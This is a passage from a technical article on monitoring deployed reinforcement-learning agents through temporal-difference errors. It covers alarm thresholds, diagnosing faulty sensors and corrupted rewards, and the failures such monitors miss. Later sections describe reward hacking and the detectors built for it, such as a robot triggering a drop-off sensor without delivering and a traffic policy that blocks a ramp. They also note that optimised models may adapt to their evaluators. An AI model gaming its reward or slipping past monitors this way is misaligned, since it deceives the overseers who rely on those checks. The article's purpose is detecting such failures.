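The paper reports accuracy only as *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curves, one for each change. An ROC curve shows how the share of changes detected rises with the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. This is useful for comparing detectors, but a user also needs to know which threshold to choose, how many false alarms it gives per hour of normal operation and how long it takes to detect a change. The paper doesn't give these figures, which are especially important because every radio runs its own monitor. If each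 monitor gives one false alarm a day, a network of 50 radios gives 50 a day.

Neither test shows that DeepADMR's alarms reliably indicate that the policy is failing. The routing policy has been shown to work properly in larger networks, so an alarm in a 50-radio network may only mean that the network is unfamiliar. The jamming test is easy because the reward includes a penalty for missing acknowledgements. Simply counting those might have detected the jammer as quickly, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods. Its conclusion also mentions changes in mobility and traffic, but it provides no ROC curves for them.

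### TD errors in monitors from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often mentions TD errors as a sign of change without testing them as an alarm. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) lists them among the early strategies for detecting drift and proposes comparing sequences of the agent's behaviour instead.

*GB-DQN* (Lee and Lee, 2025) comes closer to using TD errors as an alarm. Its agent responds to a change in the environment by freezing its existing value networks and training another one to correct their TD errors. Lee and Lee state that a non-trivial change must produce a TD error, and that this justifies using such errors to trigger the response. However, in their experiments the changes came at fixed times, and no detector had to find them. In the simulated Acrobot task, for example, gravity changed at episode 150 and mass at episode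 250, and the agent added a network each time. Lee and Lee leave automatic detection to future work. Their theoretical result doesn't show that detection would work, because the TD error a change produces can be too small to distinguish from noise.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal-difference learning differently. They train a value function to predict whether a robot will succeed, and their alarm fires when the predicted probability of success is too low, so it responds to the value rather than the error. The two are closely related, because if there is no reward before the end and γ is 1, the errors add up to the change in value. Suppose the probability of success falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 over 60 steps. Each error is only −0.01, which a single-step threshold would miss, but their sum is −0.6. If a task is difficult from the start and begins with a probability of 0.3, an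 alarm on the value may fire at once, whereas an alarm on the errors would not, because nothing surprising has happened.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) monitors a robot with a learned model that predicts future observations and rewards. The model's prediction errors stay nearly flat in normal operation, so the paper found a plain threshold sufficient. TD errors from an accurate critic in a predictable task might be equally easy to monitor, but noisier TD errors make the alarm depend more on adding up evidence over time.

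None of the eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the TD error. Adding one that does looks straightforward, because the benchmark accepts new detectors, its records include rewards, and its moon-lander agent was trained with a Q critic. Researchers could then compare a TD-error alarm with other detectors on the same faults and measure its false alarms and detection delay, which neither White nor Yahja and colleagues reported.

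## Finding out what caused an alarm

An alarm shows that something has gone differently from the forecast, but the same error can have several causes. In the corridor example, where positions A, B and C have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, all of these events give an error of −1.71 as the robot leaves B:

- *A bad action.* The robot turns round and walks back to A. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.
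- *A changed environment.* The robot tries to walk forward, but the floor is now slippery and it slides back to A. The calculation is the same.
- *A broken sensor.* The robot reaches C as usual, but its position sensor reports A. The calculation is again the same.
- *A faulty reward.* The robot reaches C and its position sensor works, but the reward arrives as −1.71 instead of 0. The error is −1.71 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = −1.71.

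The temporal-difference error is identical in all four cases, so no threshold or scale can separate them. To tell them apart, a team needs the errors on neighbouring steps, the action the robot took, and separate predictions of the reward and the next observation.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Suppose the team has both a V critic and a Q critic, and also a model that predicts the immediate reward from the state, the action and the next state. If r̂ is this prediction, the V critic's error splits into three parts:

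δ = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [r − r̂] + [r̂ + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) and r̂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the parts always add up to δ, even if the predictions are wrong. If the predictions are accurate, the parts measure the agent's choice, the departure from the usual reward for such a step, and the luck or change in where the action led. In the corridor, with r̂ = 0 for every step that stays inside, they are:

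| Event at B | Choice | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot turns back | −1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot slides back | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| Sensor reports A instead of C | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| Reward arrives as −1.71 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 |

The slide and the sensor fault still look alike until the next step. After the slide, the robot really is at A, and walking to B gives an error of 0. After the sensor fault, the robot is really at C, so its next step takes it out of the door, and the error is 10 + 0 − 8.1 = +1.9. Discounted to the start of the episode, the sensor fault's two errors cancel (0.9 × −1.71 + 0.81 × 1.9 = 0) because the wrong reading did not change the rewards the robot collected. If the policy had reacted to the reading by turning round, the robot would have lost time and the errors would not have cancelled.

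The reward prediction should use the next state because a real change can alter the reward too. On the slow bridge from the first section, the reward is minus the minutes taken. A prediction from the state and action alone would be −15, so it would be wrong by 10 both when the crossing really takes 25 minutes and when a faulty timer records 25 for a 15-minute crossing. A prediction that also uses the car's clock at the far end would be −25 for the slow crossing, which matches the reward, so only the faulty timer would leave a difference of 10.

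### A diagnostic procedure

The checks below start with the easiest to run. The first four need only stored records, the next three need additional models, and the last requires the agent to act again.

1. Run the monitor on old nominal data. A frozen critic should give the same errors as before. If it doesn't, someone has changed the software, the reward units or the critic, and the alarm may have nothing to do with the agent.
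2. Look at the sign. A run of positive errors can come from an easier environment or from a reward that is too high.
3. Find out when the errors began and how long they lasted. With CUSUM, the last step at which the running sum was zero is a good estimate of the start. A single error suggests bad luck, and a lasting shift suggests a change or a fault. A negative error followed closely by a positive one suggests a misread state.
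4. Group the errors by place or phase of the task, and compare each group's average with its nominal average. Errors in one place suggest a local change, whereas errors everywhere suggest a fault in the robot or the reward system. The cause may lie further along the route than the error, because a critic that sees rain lowers its forecast before the car reaches any traffic.
5. Compare the errors from the V critic and the Q critic. If only the V critic's error is unusual, the agent probably chose a bad action that had its normal consequences.
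6. Compare the reward with its separate prediction.
7. Compare the next observation with its prediction, one sensor at a time. A mismatch in a single sensor suggests that this sensor is broken, especially if another instrument disagrees with it.
8. Repeat the situation if that is safe, and change one thing at a time. If a second robot gets the same errors in the same corridor, the cause is probably the corridor or a shared reward system. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the first robot.

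Repeating the situation is also the best way to test whether an alarm was caused by bad luck. If an event happens on one normal run in 20, the chance that it happens on three further runs in a row is 1 in 8,000. But some situations are too dangerous to repeat, such as a robot falling down a flight of stairs.

An environment can improve without causing positive TD errors. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested agents in a grid world where lava became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Some agents never found the shortcut. An agent that keeps to its old route gets the same rewards as before, so its TD errors stay normal.

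The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause if the critics and models are accurate. The last column gives the explanation that is hardest to rule out.

| Cause | Duration | Unusual error in | Immediate reward | Next observation | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Once | V and Q | Normal or unusual | Normal or unusual | A fault that comes and goes |
| Bad action | Whenever the agent repeats it | V only | As predicted | As predicted | A wrong Q value for a rare action |
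| Environment responds differently | Lasting, often in one place | V and Q | As predicted | Unusual | Broken sensor |
| Broken sensor | Lasting, often with errors of both signs | V and Q | Usually as predicted | Unusual, often in one sensor | Changed environment |
| Task really pays a different reward | Lasting | V and Q | Unusual | As predicted | Faulty reward |
| Faulty reward | Lasting | V and Q | Unusual | As predicted | Task that pays a different reward |

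One event can also cause two problems at once. In the DeepADMR test, the jammer could stop both packets and acknowledgements from arriving, and the errors alone don't show how much each problem contributed.

### Tracking rewards and observations separately

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach keep the prediction errors for rewards and observations separate, as in steps 6 and 7. They do this because reward errors may come rarely or late, and observation errors do not show whether the change affects the task.

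Their robots use a learned world model to predict the next 15 steps. The *reward residual* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual rewards over those steps. The *observation residual* is the same average for observations, also taken over all the state variables. The system keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of each residual and registers a change when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean. It then starts retraining the world model and the policy. The system must wait for all 15 steps to calculate a residual, which takes 0.75 seconds on their model car.

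| Robot and change | First signs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking figure, gear ratio of one joint halved | Reward fell and the reward residual rose. The observation residual varied between runs | Most measures were close to normal within 10,000 steps (2 minutes) |
| Simulated four-legged robot, one hind leg limited to a third of its speed | Reward fell as the robot tripped | Stable walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
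| Model car moved from a simulator to a real track | The observation residual jumped at once, and reward fell soon after | Steadier driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes), and rewards like those in the simulator after about 40,000 |
| The same car with socks on its rear wheels | Reward fell by about 20%, and the observation residual hardly rose | About 10,000 steps, after which the car drove more slowly |

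The two tests on the car support tracking both signals. The observations gave the earlier warning when the car moved from the simulator to the real world, while the reward showed the problem more clearly when the car had socks on its wheels.

The socks test also shows why a team should keep a separate residual for each sensor. The car sometimes spun in corners, and the error in its predicted angular velocity peaked clearly, but Domberg and Schildbach think that averaging over all the variables hid the peak. If a robot has 20 variables with similar residuals and one of them becomes ten times larger, the average rises by only 45%. Separate residuals also help more with diagnosis, because a team that sees a fault in turning can look at the tyres.

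In this system, the reward residual can be high even when the reward is not faulty. Nobody altered the walking figure's reward, but the residual was high because the world model predicted rewards for a figure that would stay upright, and the figure kept losing its balance. This is another reason to predict the reward from the state the robot actually reached.

All four tests changed the robot or its surroundings. Domberg and Schildbach leave changes to the reward function for future work. Their results therefore support using separate residuals to detect changes, but they don't show whether the residuals can identify a faulty reward.

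### Step sizes as a sign of sensor trouble

If the critic keeps learning, its *step sizes* can provide another clue. A step size determines how far each TD error changes the critic's weights. Developers usually choose one fixed step size, but TIDBD (Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta) keeps a separate one for every input feature. It increases a feature's step size when successive errors push that feature's weight in the same direction, so that the critic learns faster, and reduces it when they push the weight back and forth. The step sizes therefore record which errors were systematic and which were mostly noise.

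Günther, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, tested this on a robotic arm designed for people with amputations. The system learned one prediction for each of the arm's 108 sensor readings, looking about 2.65 seconds ahead. They recorded the arm for 30 minutes, alternating between five minutes of rest and five minutes of movement. They then replaced the readings from the four elbow sensors, using a constant with a little noise to imitate stuck sensors and strong random noise to imitate broken ones.

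With stuck sensors, the largest step sizes rose to about 0.005, twice the normal maximum of 0.00255. With broken sensors, the average step size for the elbow predictions fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037, as expected when the signal is pure noise. Günther, Kearney and colleagues (2019) suggest in an extended abstract, *Meta-learning for Predictive Knowledge Architectures*, that a system could identify certain sensor failures by monitoring a group of step sizes.

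The increase for stuck sensors was surprising because a nearly constant signal contains little to learn. Günther and colleagues think it came from the way they encoded the inputs. The encoding represents each set of readings by whichever of 30,000 random reference points are nearest. Slight noise kept changing which points those were, so the critic had to learn almost the same value again for each new set. A stuck sensor might produce a different pattern with another encoding, so a team would have to simulate these faults on its own robot before relying on step sizes.

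The step sizes also don't clearly show which sensor failed. When the elbow sensors were stuck, step sizes rose for the other 104 predictions as well, since every prediction used all the sensors as inputs. The experiment didn't change the environment, so it can't show whether a heavier load, for example, would produce the same pattern as a stuck sensor. It compared step sizes at the end of the recording and didn't measure detection delay or false alarms.

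TIDBD needs a critic that keeps learning, which could run alongside the frozen one. It also takes more computing. In Günther and colleagues' tests, it increased the time to update all the predictions from 0.025 to 0.28 seconds, slightly longer than the arm's average step of 0.265 seconds. They cite their 2018 paper, *Predictions, Surprise, and Predictions of Surprise in General Value Function Architectures*, for the broader idea that an agent's internal learning signals can help it understand its own functioning.

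### Why the reward record can't reveal a faulty reward

The last two rows of the diagnostic table have the same pattern. If the corridor robot receives 5 at the door instead of 10, either the task's reward is now 5 or the reward system is reporting the wrong number. The error is −5 in both cases, and it stays −5 however often the robot repeats the run.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this problem. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a *corruption function* maps the true reward to the observed one. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and the sensor then reports the maximum reward.

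The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world that gives the same observed rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror world, every true reward R becomes 1 − R, and the corruption function changes it back to R before corrupting it as in the original world. If the agent observes a reward of 1 in the shower, either the true reward is 1 and the sensor is accurate, or the true reward is 0 and the sensor reports the opposite.

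An agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 on each step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy. Everitt and colleagues show that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, however much experience it has.

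The theorem allows every conceivable corruption, while an operator can usually rule some out. However, Everitt and colleagues show that some natural restrictions are not enough. Even if at most two states have corrupt rewards and most states have high true rewards, an agent may settle in a state with a high observed reward but the lowest true reward. This can happen even to an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones.

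Information about a state's reward is more helpful when it comes from somewhere other than that state. Suppose one state shows a reward of 0 and another shows 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If each reward is visible only from its own state, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can observe both rewards from both states and sees the same pair of rewards from each, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

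In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it has one source known to be reliable, or more than 2q sources of which at most q are wrong, since the correct ones form a majority. A delivery robot could use the drop-off sensor, a camera and the customer's confirmation, if at most one of them can be wrong. The guarantee fails if all three reports go through the same faulty server.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change smoothly between nearby states and that corrupt ones stand out. In the paper's grid world, true rewards on neighbouring squares differ by at most 1, but a corrupt corner square has a reward of 11 next to a square with a reward of 7. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the smoothness assumption and removes the worst ones until no violations remain.

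The method works only if real rewards are smooth. In the corridor, the real reward of 10 comes right after a 0, so it also looks like a spike. The method would also miss a fault that halved every reward, because the halved rewards would be even smoother.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes instead that at each step the learner receives, at random, either the genuine reward or an arbitrary one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this assumption to false reports of the next state. The assumption suits a radio link that garbles one message in a hundred, but not a drop-off sensor that gives the same wrong reading every time. With the radio link, a team could repeat the situation and take the median reward, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

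The most direct way to find the cause of an alarm is to check a few rewards independently. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, illustrates this with a game in which one of two buttons earns a point each round and a scorekeeper reports the results. If the reports reverse after four rounds, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations fit every later report, but independently checking one of those later results distinguishes them. If the result matches the scorekeeper's report for that round, the buttons have swapped.

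One check is enough here because a faulty scorekeeper is wrong in every later round, but a real fault may be intermittent. If it affects 10% of rewards, a team needs to check 29 rewards at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong one, because the chance that all 29 are correct is 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

Nik Khah gave language models the verified result and asked whether the scorekeeper was accurate. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B almost always identified a faulty scorekeeper, but they often called an accurate one faulty. Qwen made this mistake in 58% of cases when the buttons had swapped and 38% when nothing had changed, and Llama did in 48% and 26%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, and they are far weaker than current models, so these rates may not apply to a model an operator would use now. Still, anyone who uses a language model to diagnose alarms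 should test it on cases where the reward is correct as well as cases where it is faulty. For a check this simple, a line of code that compares the scorekeeper's number with the verified one is safer.

All of this concerns rewards that become wrong after calibration. If a reward has been wrong since training, the critic has learned to predict it, so there may be no unusual error to investigate.

### Responding to an alarm

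Diagnosis takes time, and a robot may do damage in the meantime. The first response to an alarm should therefore be easy to reverse and safe under every plausible cause. Stopping is often the best choice for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for a drone in the air. A drone needs a *fallback controller*, a simpler program that can land it or bring it home. The fallback shouldn't depend on a sensor that may be faulty. If the position sensor is suspect, for example, a fallback that steers by position is no safer than the original policy.

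Asking a person is most useful when the person can observe something the monitor can't. It is hard to tell from a plot of TD errors whether a robot is behaving normally, but a person who can see whether the parcel arrived can provide the independent check that the recorded rewards lack. The person should answer before seeing the reward, so that it doesn't influence the answer.

Retraining is the right response when the task or the environment has changed and the change will last. It is still risky, because a learning agent has to try actions that may fail. Domberg and Schildbach contrast an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If a joint fails, the inspection robot may only need to learn to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could damage it or the equipment around it. The rover has no mechanic and must keep adapting. In their tests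 with the four-legged robot, one run never stabilised, and the system ended the attempt. A team should therefore set a limit on retraining and keep the old policy.

For other causes, retraining can make things worse:

- *A faulty reward.* The agent learns to pursue the fault. In Mancuso and colleagues' grid world, an agent trained on the corrupt rewards appeared to earn 73, but its true reward was 48. An agent trained on the true rewards earned 64. If the team also retrains the critic, the TD errors return to normal and the alarm stops, although the agent is now pursuing the wrong goal.
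- *A broken sensor.* The noise can spread into predictions that used to be good. When Günther and colleagues simulated broken elbow sensors, errors also rose for the 104 predictions about working sensors, and they were about 2.6 times as large with fixed step sizes as with TIDBD. It is better to repair the sensor. If nobody can, the team should remove its readings from the inputs and then retrain.
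- *A temporary change.* If a bridge loses a lane for two weeks, a retrained route planner may learn to avoid it. When the lane reopens, the planner no longer uses the bridge, so it gets no positive errors that would reveal the improvement. The reopened bridge is then like the shortcut that some of Balloch's agents never found.
- *Bad luck.* A few unlucky outcomes are a poor reason to change a policy that was right on average.

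If a bad action caused the alarm, the team needs to find out why the policy chose it before retraining. If the policy picks actions partly at random, switching off the randomness may be enough. If it makes the same mistake whenever it reaches a certain state, the team can collect more training data from that state, provided the reward and the sensors have passed their checks.

When the cause is still unclear, the agent should stay on its fallback while the team checks the reward and the sensors independently. If the team retrains the policy, it also has to retrain and recalibrate the frozen critic.

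## Events the monitor misses and false alarms it raises

Some failures never trigger the alarm that would start a diagnosis. The TD error can stay normal when the critic is badly wrong, when the agent does harm that its reward doesn't account for, or when the agent has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward. The error can also be large when nothing is wrong, which causes a false alarm.

### Small errors do not prove accurate values

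Suppose a critic's prediction is too high by the same amount, c, in every state. Its error on each step is then

r + γ[V(s′) + c] − [V(s) + c] = δ − (1 − γ)c

With γ = 0.99, a critic that overestimates every state's value by 100 shifts each TD error by only −1. If the TD errors are uncorrelated and usually have a standard deviation of 10, a team would have to average about 900 of them before the shift was three times the standard deviation of the average.

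A frozen critic can become very inaccurate after deployment while the TD error shifts only slightly. Suppose a fault lowers every reward by 1 in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of every state falls by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the critic's estimates are now 100 too high, but the TD error shifts by only −1 per step. An operator who sees a lasting shift of −1 can multiply it by 100 to estimate the long-run loss.

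Value errors can also cancel completely. In the corridor, the correct values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose a critic predicts twice as much, 16.2, 18 and 20:

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 18 − 16.2 = 0
- B to C: 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0
- C to the door: 10 + 0 − 20 = −10

The monitor can miss value estimates that are too high. If the excess grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, discounting cancels the growth, and the mistake produces a temporal-difference error only at the end of the episode. If the team doesn't measure the final reward and leaves that step out of the record, every recorded error is zero. The team can catch the mistake by measuring the reward on a sample of complete runs and comparing the returns with the predicted values, but collecting the missing rewards takes time.

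In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compare the Bellman error, the average TD error in a state, with the *value error*, the difference between the predicted value and the true one. They prove that if the Bellman error has an average size of 1 and γ is 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If the data lack some of the steps that follow the recorded ones, the value error can be arbitrarily large even when the Bellman error is zero on every recorded step, as in the corridor without its last step.

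They then tested critics on five simulated robots. The simulators and policies had no randomness, so the TD error and the Bellman error were identical. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, trains a critic to reduce its squared TD errors. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, trains it towards the reward plus the discounted value from an older copy of the critic. With a million steps of data from the policy itself, Bellman residual minimisation gave the smallest TD errors but typically the largest value errors. The contrast was greater when the data came from a noisier version of the policy. The table shows results for two of the robots at the highest noise level, where half the actions were random, with value error given as a share of the average true value.

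| Robot | Training method | Mean squared TD error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.09 | 50% |
| HalfCheetah | Fitted Q-evaluation | 144 | 25% |
| Humanoid | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Humanoid | Fitted Q-evaluation | 484 | 10% |

On the humanoid, one critic had nearly 7,000 times the squared TD error of the other but was about six times as accurate. This happens because value errors in the same direction cancel from one step to the next, while errors in random directions do not. For example, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere is as accurate as one that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, but at γ = 0.99 the magnitude of the Bellman error is 0.01 for the first and about 1 for the second.

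A team therefore can't judge a critic by how small its nominal errors are. The result is less of a problem for the alarm, which compares a frozen critic's errors with earlier errors from the same critic. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the two kinds of error were strongly correlated among critics trained by the same method when the data came from the policy itself.

### When TD errors do indicate accuracy

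In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) responded to the pessimism about Bellman errors. They wanted to use these errors to choose the best of many Q critics from recorded data alone. They argued that earlier attempts had failed for avoidable reasons: researchers had estimated the Bellman error badly, used data that covered too few situations, or compared only poor critics.

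One method trains another network to predict the average of the reward plus the discounted next value for each state and action. The difference between this prediction and the critic's value estimates the Bellman error with much less noise than single TD errors. A test on four Atari games used the method to pick five policies out of 100. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible choice and 100% the best, it scored 81% in Breakout and 65% in Seaquest, compared with 64% and 47% for raw squared TD errors. It took less than ten minutes on small tasks but almost a week per Atari dataset on six A100 graphics processors.

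The method still needs some good critics to choose from. In a small test problem, among the critics with high Bellman errors, the policy of the one that looked best scored 0.185, while another's scored 0.953.

In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that high TD errors on held-out steps were the main cause of poor performance in simulated control tasks with limited data. Choosing training settings that lowered these errors worked well across tasks. This is compatible with Fujimoto and colleagues' findings, because large errors on held-out data are a good reason to suspect that a critic has overfitted, even though small ones don't prove that it is accurate.

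A less demanding check groups states by their predicted value and tests whether each group's prediction matches the average of the reward plus the discounted next value. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) call this property Bellman calibration in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They correct a critic that lacks it by repeatedly replacing each group's prediction with this average. In the corridor with doubled values, the first round would correct C from 20 to 10, the second B from 18 to 9, and the third A from 16.2 to 8.1.

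The correction can't distinguish between states that the critic values equally. Suppose the critic predicts 5 for both a clear pavement worth 8 and a blocked one worth 2. If the robot meets them equally often, 5 is the correct average for the group but wrong for each state. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore call calibration "a minimal reliability requirement, not a guarantee of value accuracy".

Training a model to predict the TD errors doesn't solve the problem either. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) explains that such a model estimates the Bellman error, and that even the exact Bellman error in a state may not reveal the value error there. In the doubled corridor, A and B both have a Bellman error of 0, but their value errors are 8.1 and 9.

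### Wrong but consistent values in unfamiliar states

A neural network outputs a value for any input, including one unlike its training data. If its values for consecutive unfamiliar states are consistent with each other and with the rewards received, the TD errors stay small even if all those values are wrong.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such a critic in CoinRun, a video game where an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They compared the critic's values for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible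 difference.

Langosco and colleagues did not monitor TD errors, but we can estimate them from the formula. As the agent runs past the coin, the predicted value rises much as it did in training, so the errors look normal. Suppose the predicted value is 10 at the wall, γ is 0.99 and no reward comes. Each step at the wall then gives an error of 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. The agent has missed the task's entire reward, but each error the monitor records is only a hundredth of that reward.

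A time limit may end the episode before the sum of these errors becomes large. If the monitor sets the value after the time limit to 0, the last error is −10. If it treats the time limit as an interruption and uses the critic's value for the next state, as some training code does, the error does not jump at the end.

More varied training greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins across the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Varying the coin's position is easy in a game that generates its own levels, but the designers have to know in advance that the position might change. For changes that nobody anticipated, the monitor should be paired with a detector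 of unfamiliar situations, such as the transition model in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025).

### Harm that the reward does not measure

The TD error is calculated only from the reward and predictions of it, so harm that the reward leaves out can't affect it directly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from simulated traffic, in which a policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars slightly, while policies with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. Cars on the motorway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so stopping raises the average speed but leaves the passengers on the ramp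 stuck. A critic trained with this policy would predict the high speeds correctly, and its errors would average zero.

In another simulation, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its reward counts health risk but not money. The larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, but at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall, which matters to a patient who can't afford it.

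A team can measure the missing quantity, in this case waiting time, and monitor it separately. However, a value function trained on waiting times under the policy that blocks the ramp would learn to predict long waits, so its errors would also be normal. The team would have to train it on an acceptable policy or set a limit on waiting time. Both options require someone to anticipate the harm and pay for the measurements.

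### Loopholes learned during training

The monitor can also miss behaviour that earns reward but that the designers never wanted. Suppose a delivery robot learns during training that it can trigger the drop-off sensor without delivering a parcel. By the end of training, the critic predicts the reward of 10 for doing this, so the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 and the monitor raises no alarm. If a technician later repairs the sensor, the error becomes −10 when the robot next tries this, and the monitor raises an alarm.

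The monitor would have been more likely to catch the trick during training, when the critic did not yet predict the reward and the trick produced positive errors. But every genuine improvement in the policy also produces positive errors, so someone would have to look at what the agent was doing at the time to tell the two apart.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four environments. Five of them led to policies with low true reward, and in four of these the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew. These drops were hard to predict from trends in smaller networks, so the researchers set up a detection task, Polynomaly, in which a detector must separate acceptable policies from problematic ones without seeing the true reward. The detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible.

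The detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. The table shows results for two summaries of the differences over a run, the average and the range. Each result is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

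| Task and flaw in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed counted only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID restrictions, political cost ignored | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither summary works well on every task. The comparison is also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, and none of the detectors uses TD errors. A team could try computing them with a critic trained on the trusted policy. A policy that exploits the reward would earn more than this critic predicts and so produce positive errors, but a policy that was better at the job would do the same.

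Measuring the true objective separately makes detection easier. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed reward, and tested them in 15 environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combination found 81.7% of those with reward hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. But two of the six detectors, including the one for behaviour that satisfies the wording of the reward but not its purpose, compare the reward with a measure of the true objective. An operator who has such a measure after deployment can monitor it directly.

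Newer work looks for loopholes before deployment:

- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in test environments, so that a program can check whether an agent used them. This measures an agent's tendency to exploit known loopholes, but it can't reveal an unknown one in the real task.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an AI agent to search training logs. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut began.
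- *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a training run starts, when at least half of the agent's attempts will exploit the reward. It learns from a few earlier runs in the same environment, because a policy that rarely cheats at first may discover a loophole later and quickly come to rely on it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that simple anomaly detection is not enough for language models and that detectors also need to examine a model's internal states. It also warns that heavily optimised models can adapt to the system that evaluates them, so an accurate monitor may not stay accurate.

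### Sparse rewards delay the signal

In many tasks, the agent receives a reward only at the end. In a bicycle-balancing task that Zitovsky and colleagues used, the first non-zero reward usually comes after nearly 100 steps. Until then, a problem can change the TD error only by changing the critic's forecast, which requires the critic's input to show the problem.

Suppose a delivery robot's hatch opens and the parcel falls out ten minutes before the robot reaches the customer. If none of the critic's inputs shows the parcel, the errors stay normal for 6,000 steps at ten steps a second. The missing parcel affects the error only when the robot arrives and doesn't receive the expected reward. A faster monitor would not detect the problem sooner, because the steps before arrival contain no evidence of it.

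Rare rewards also make a gradual decline slow to detect. Suppose 95% of deliveries used to succeed and each success gives a reward of 1. With γ = 1, the total error is +0.05 for a success and −0.95 for a failure, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the success rate drops to 80%, the average error becomes −0.15. This shift takes about 19 deliveries to reach three times the standard deviation of the average, which is more than nine hours at half an hour per delivery.

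Predicting intermediate measurements as well can shorten the delay. For example, a separate value function for a load sensor's readings would show the missing weight at once. But each added prediction needs its own sensor data and calibration, and adds its own false alarms.

### Slow drift and critics that keep learning

A simple case shows how much slow drift a learning critic can absorb. Take a task in which each action is complete in itself, like the slot machine from the first section, so the error is the reward minus the value. The critic moves a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. If the reward falls by d on every step, the error settles at the level where the critic moves just as fast:

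α × |δ| = d, so |δ| = d/α

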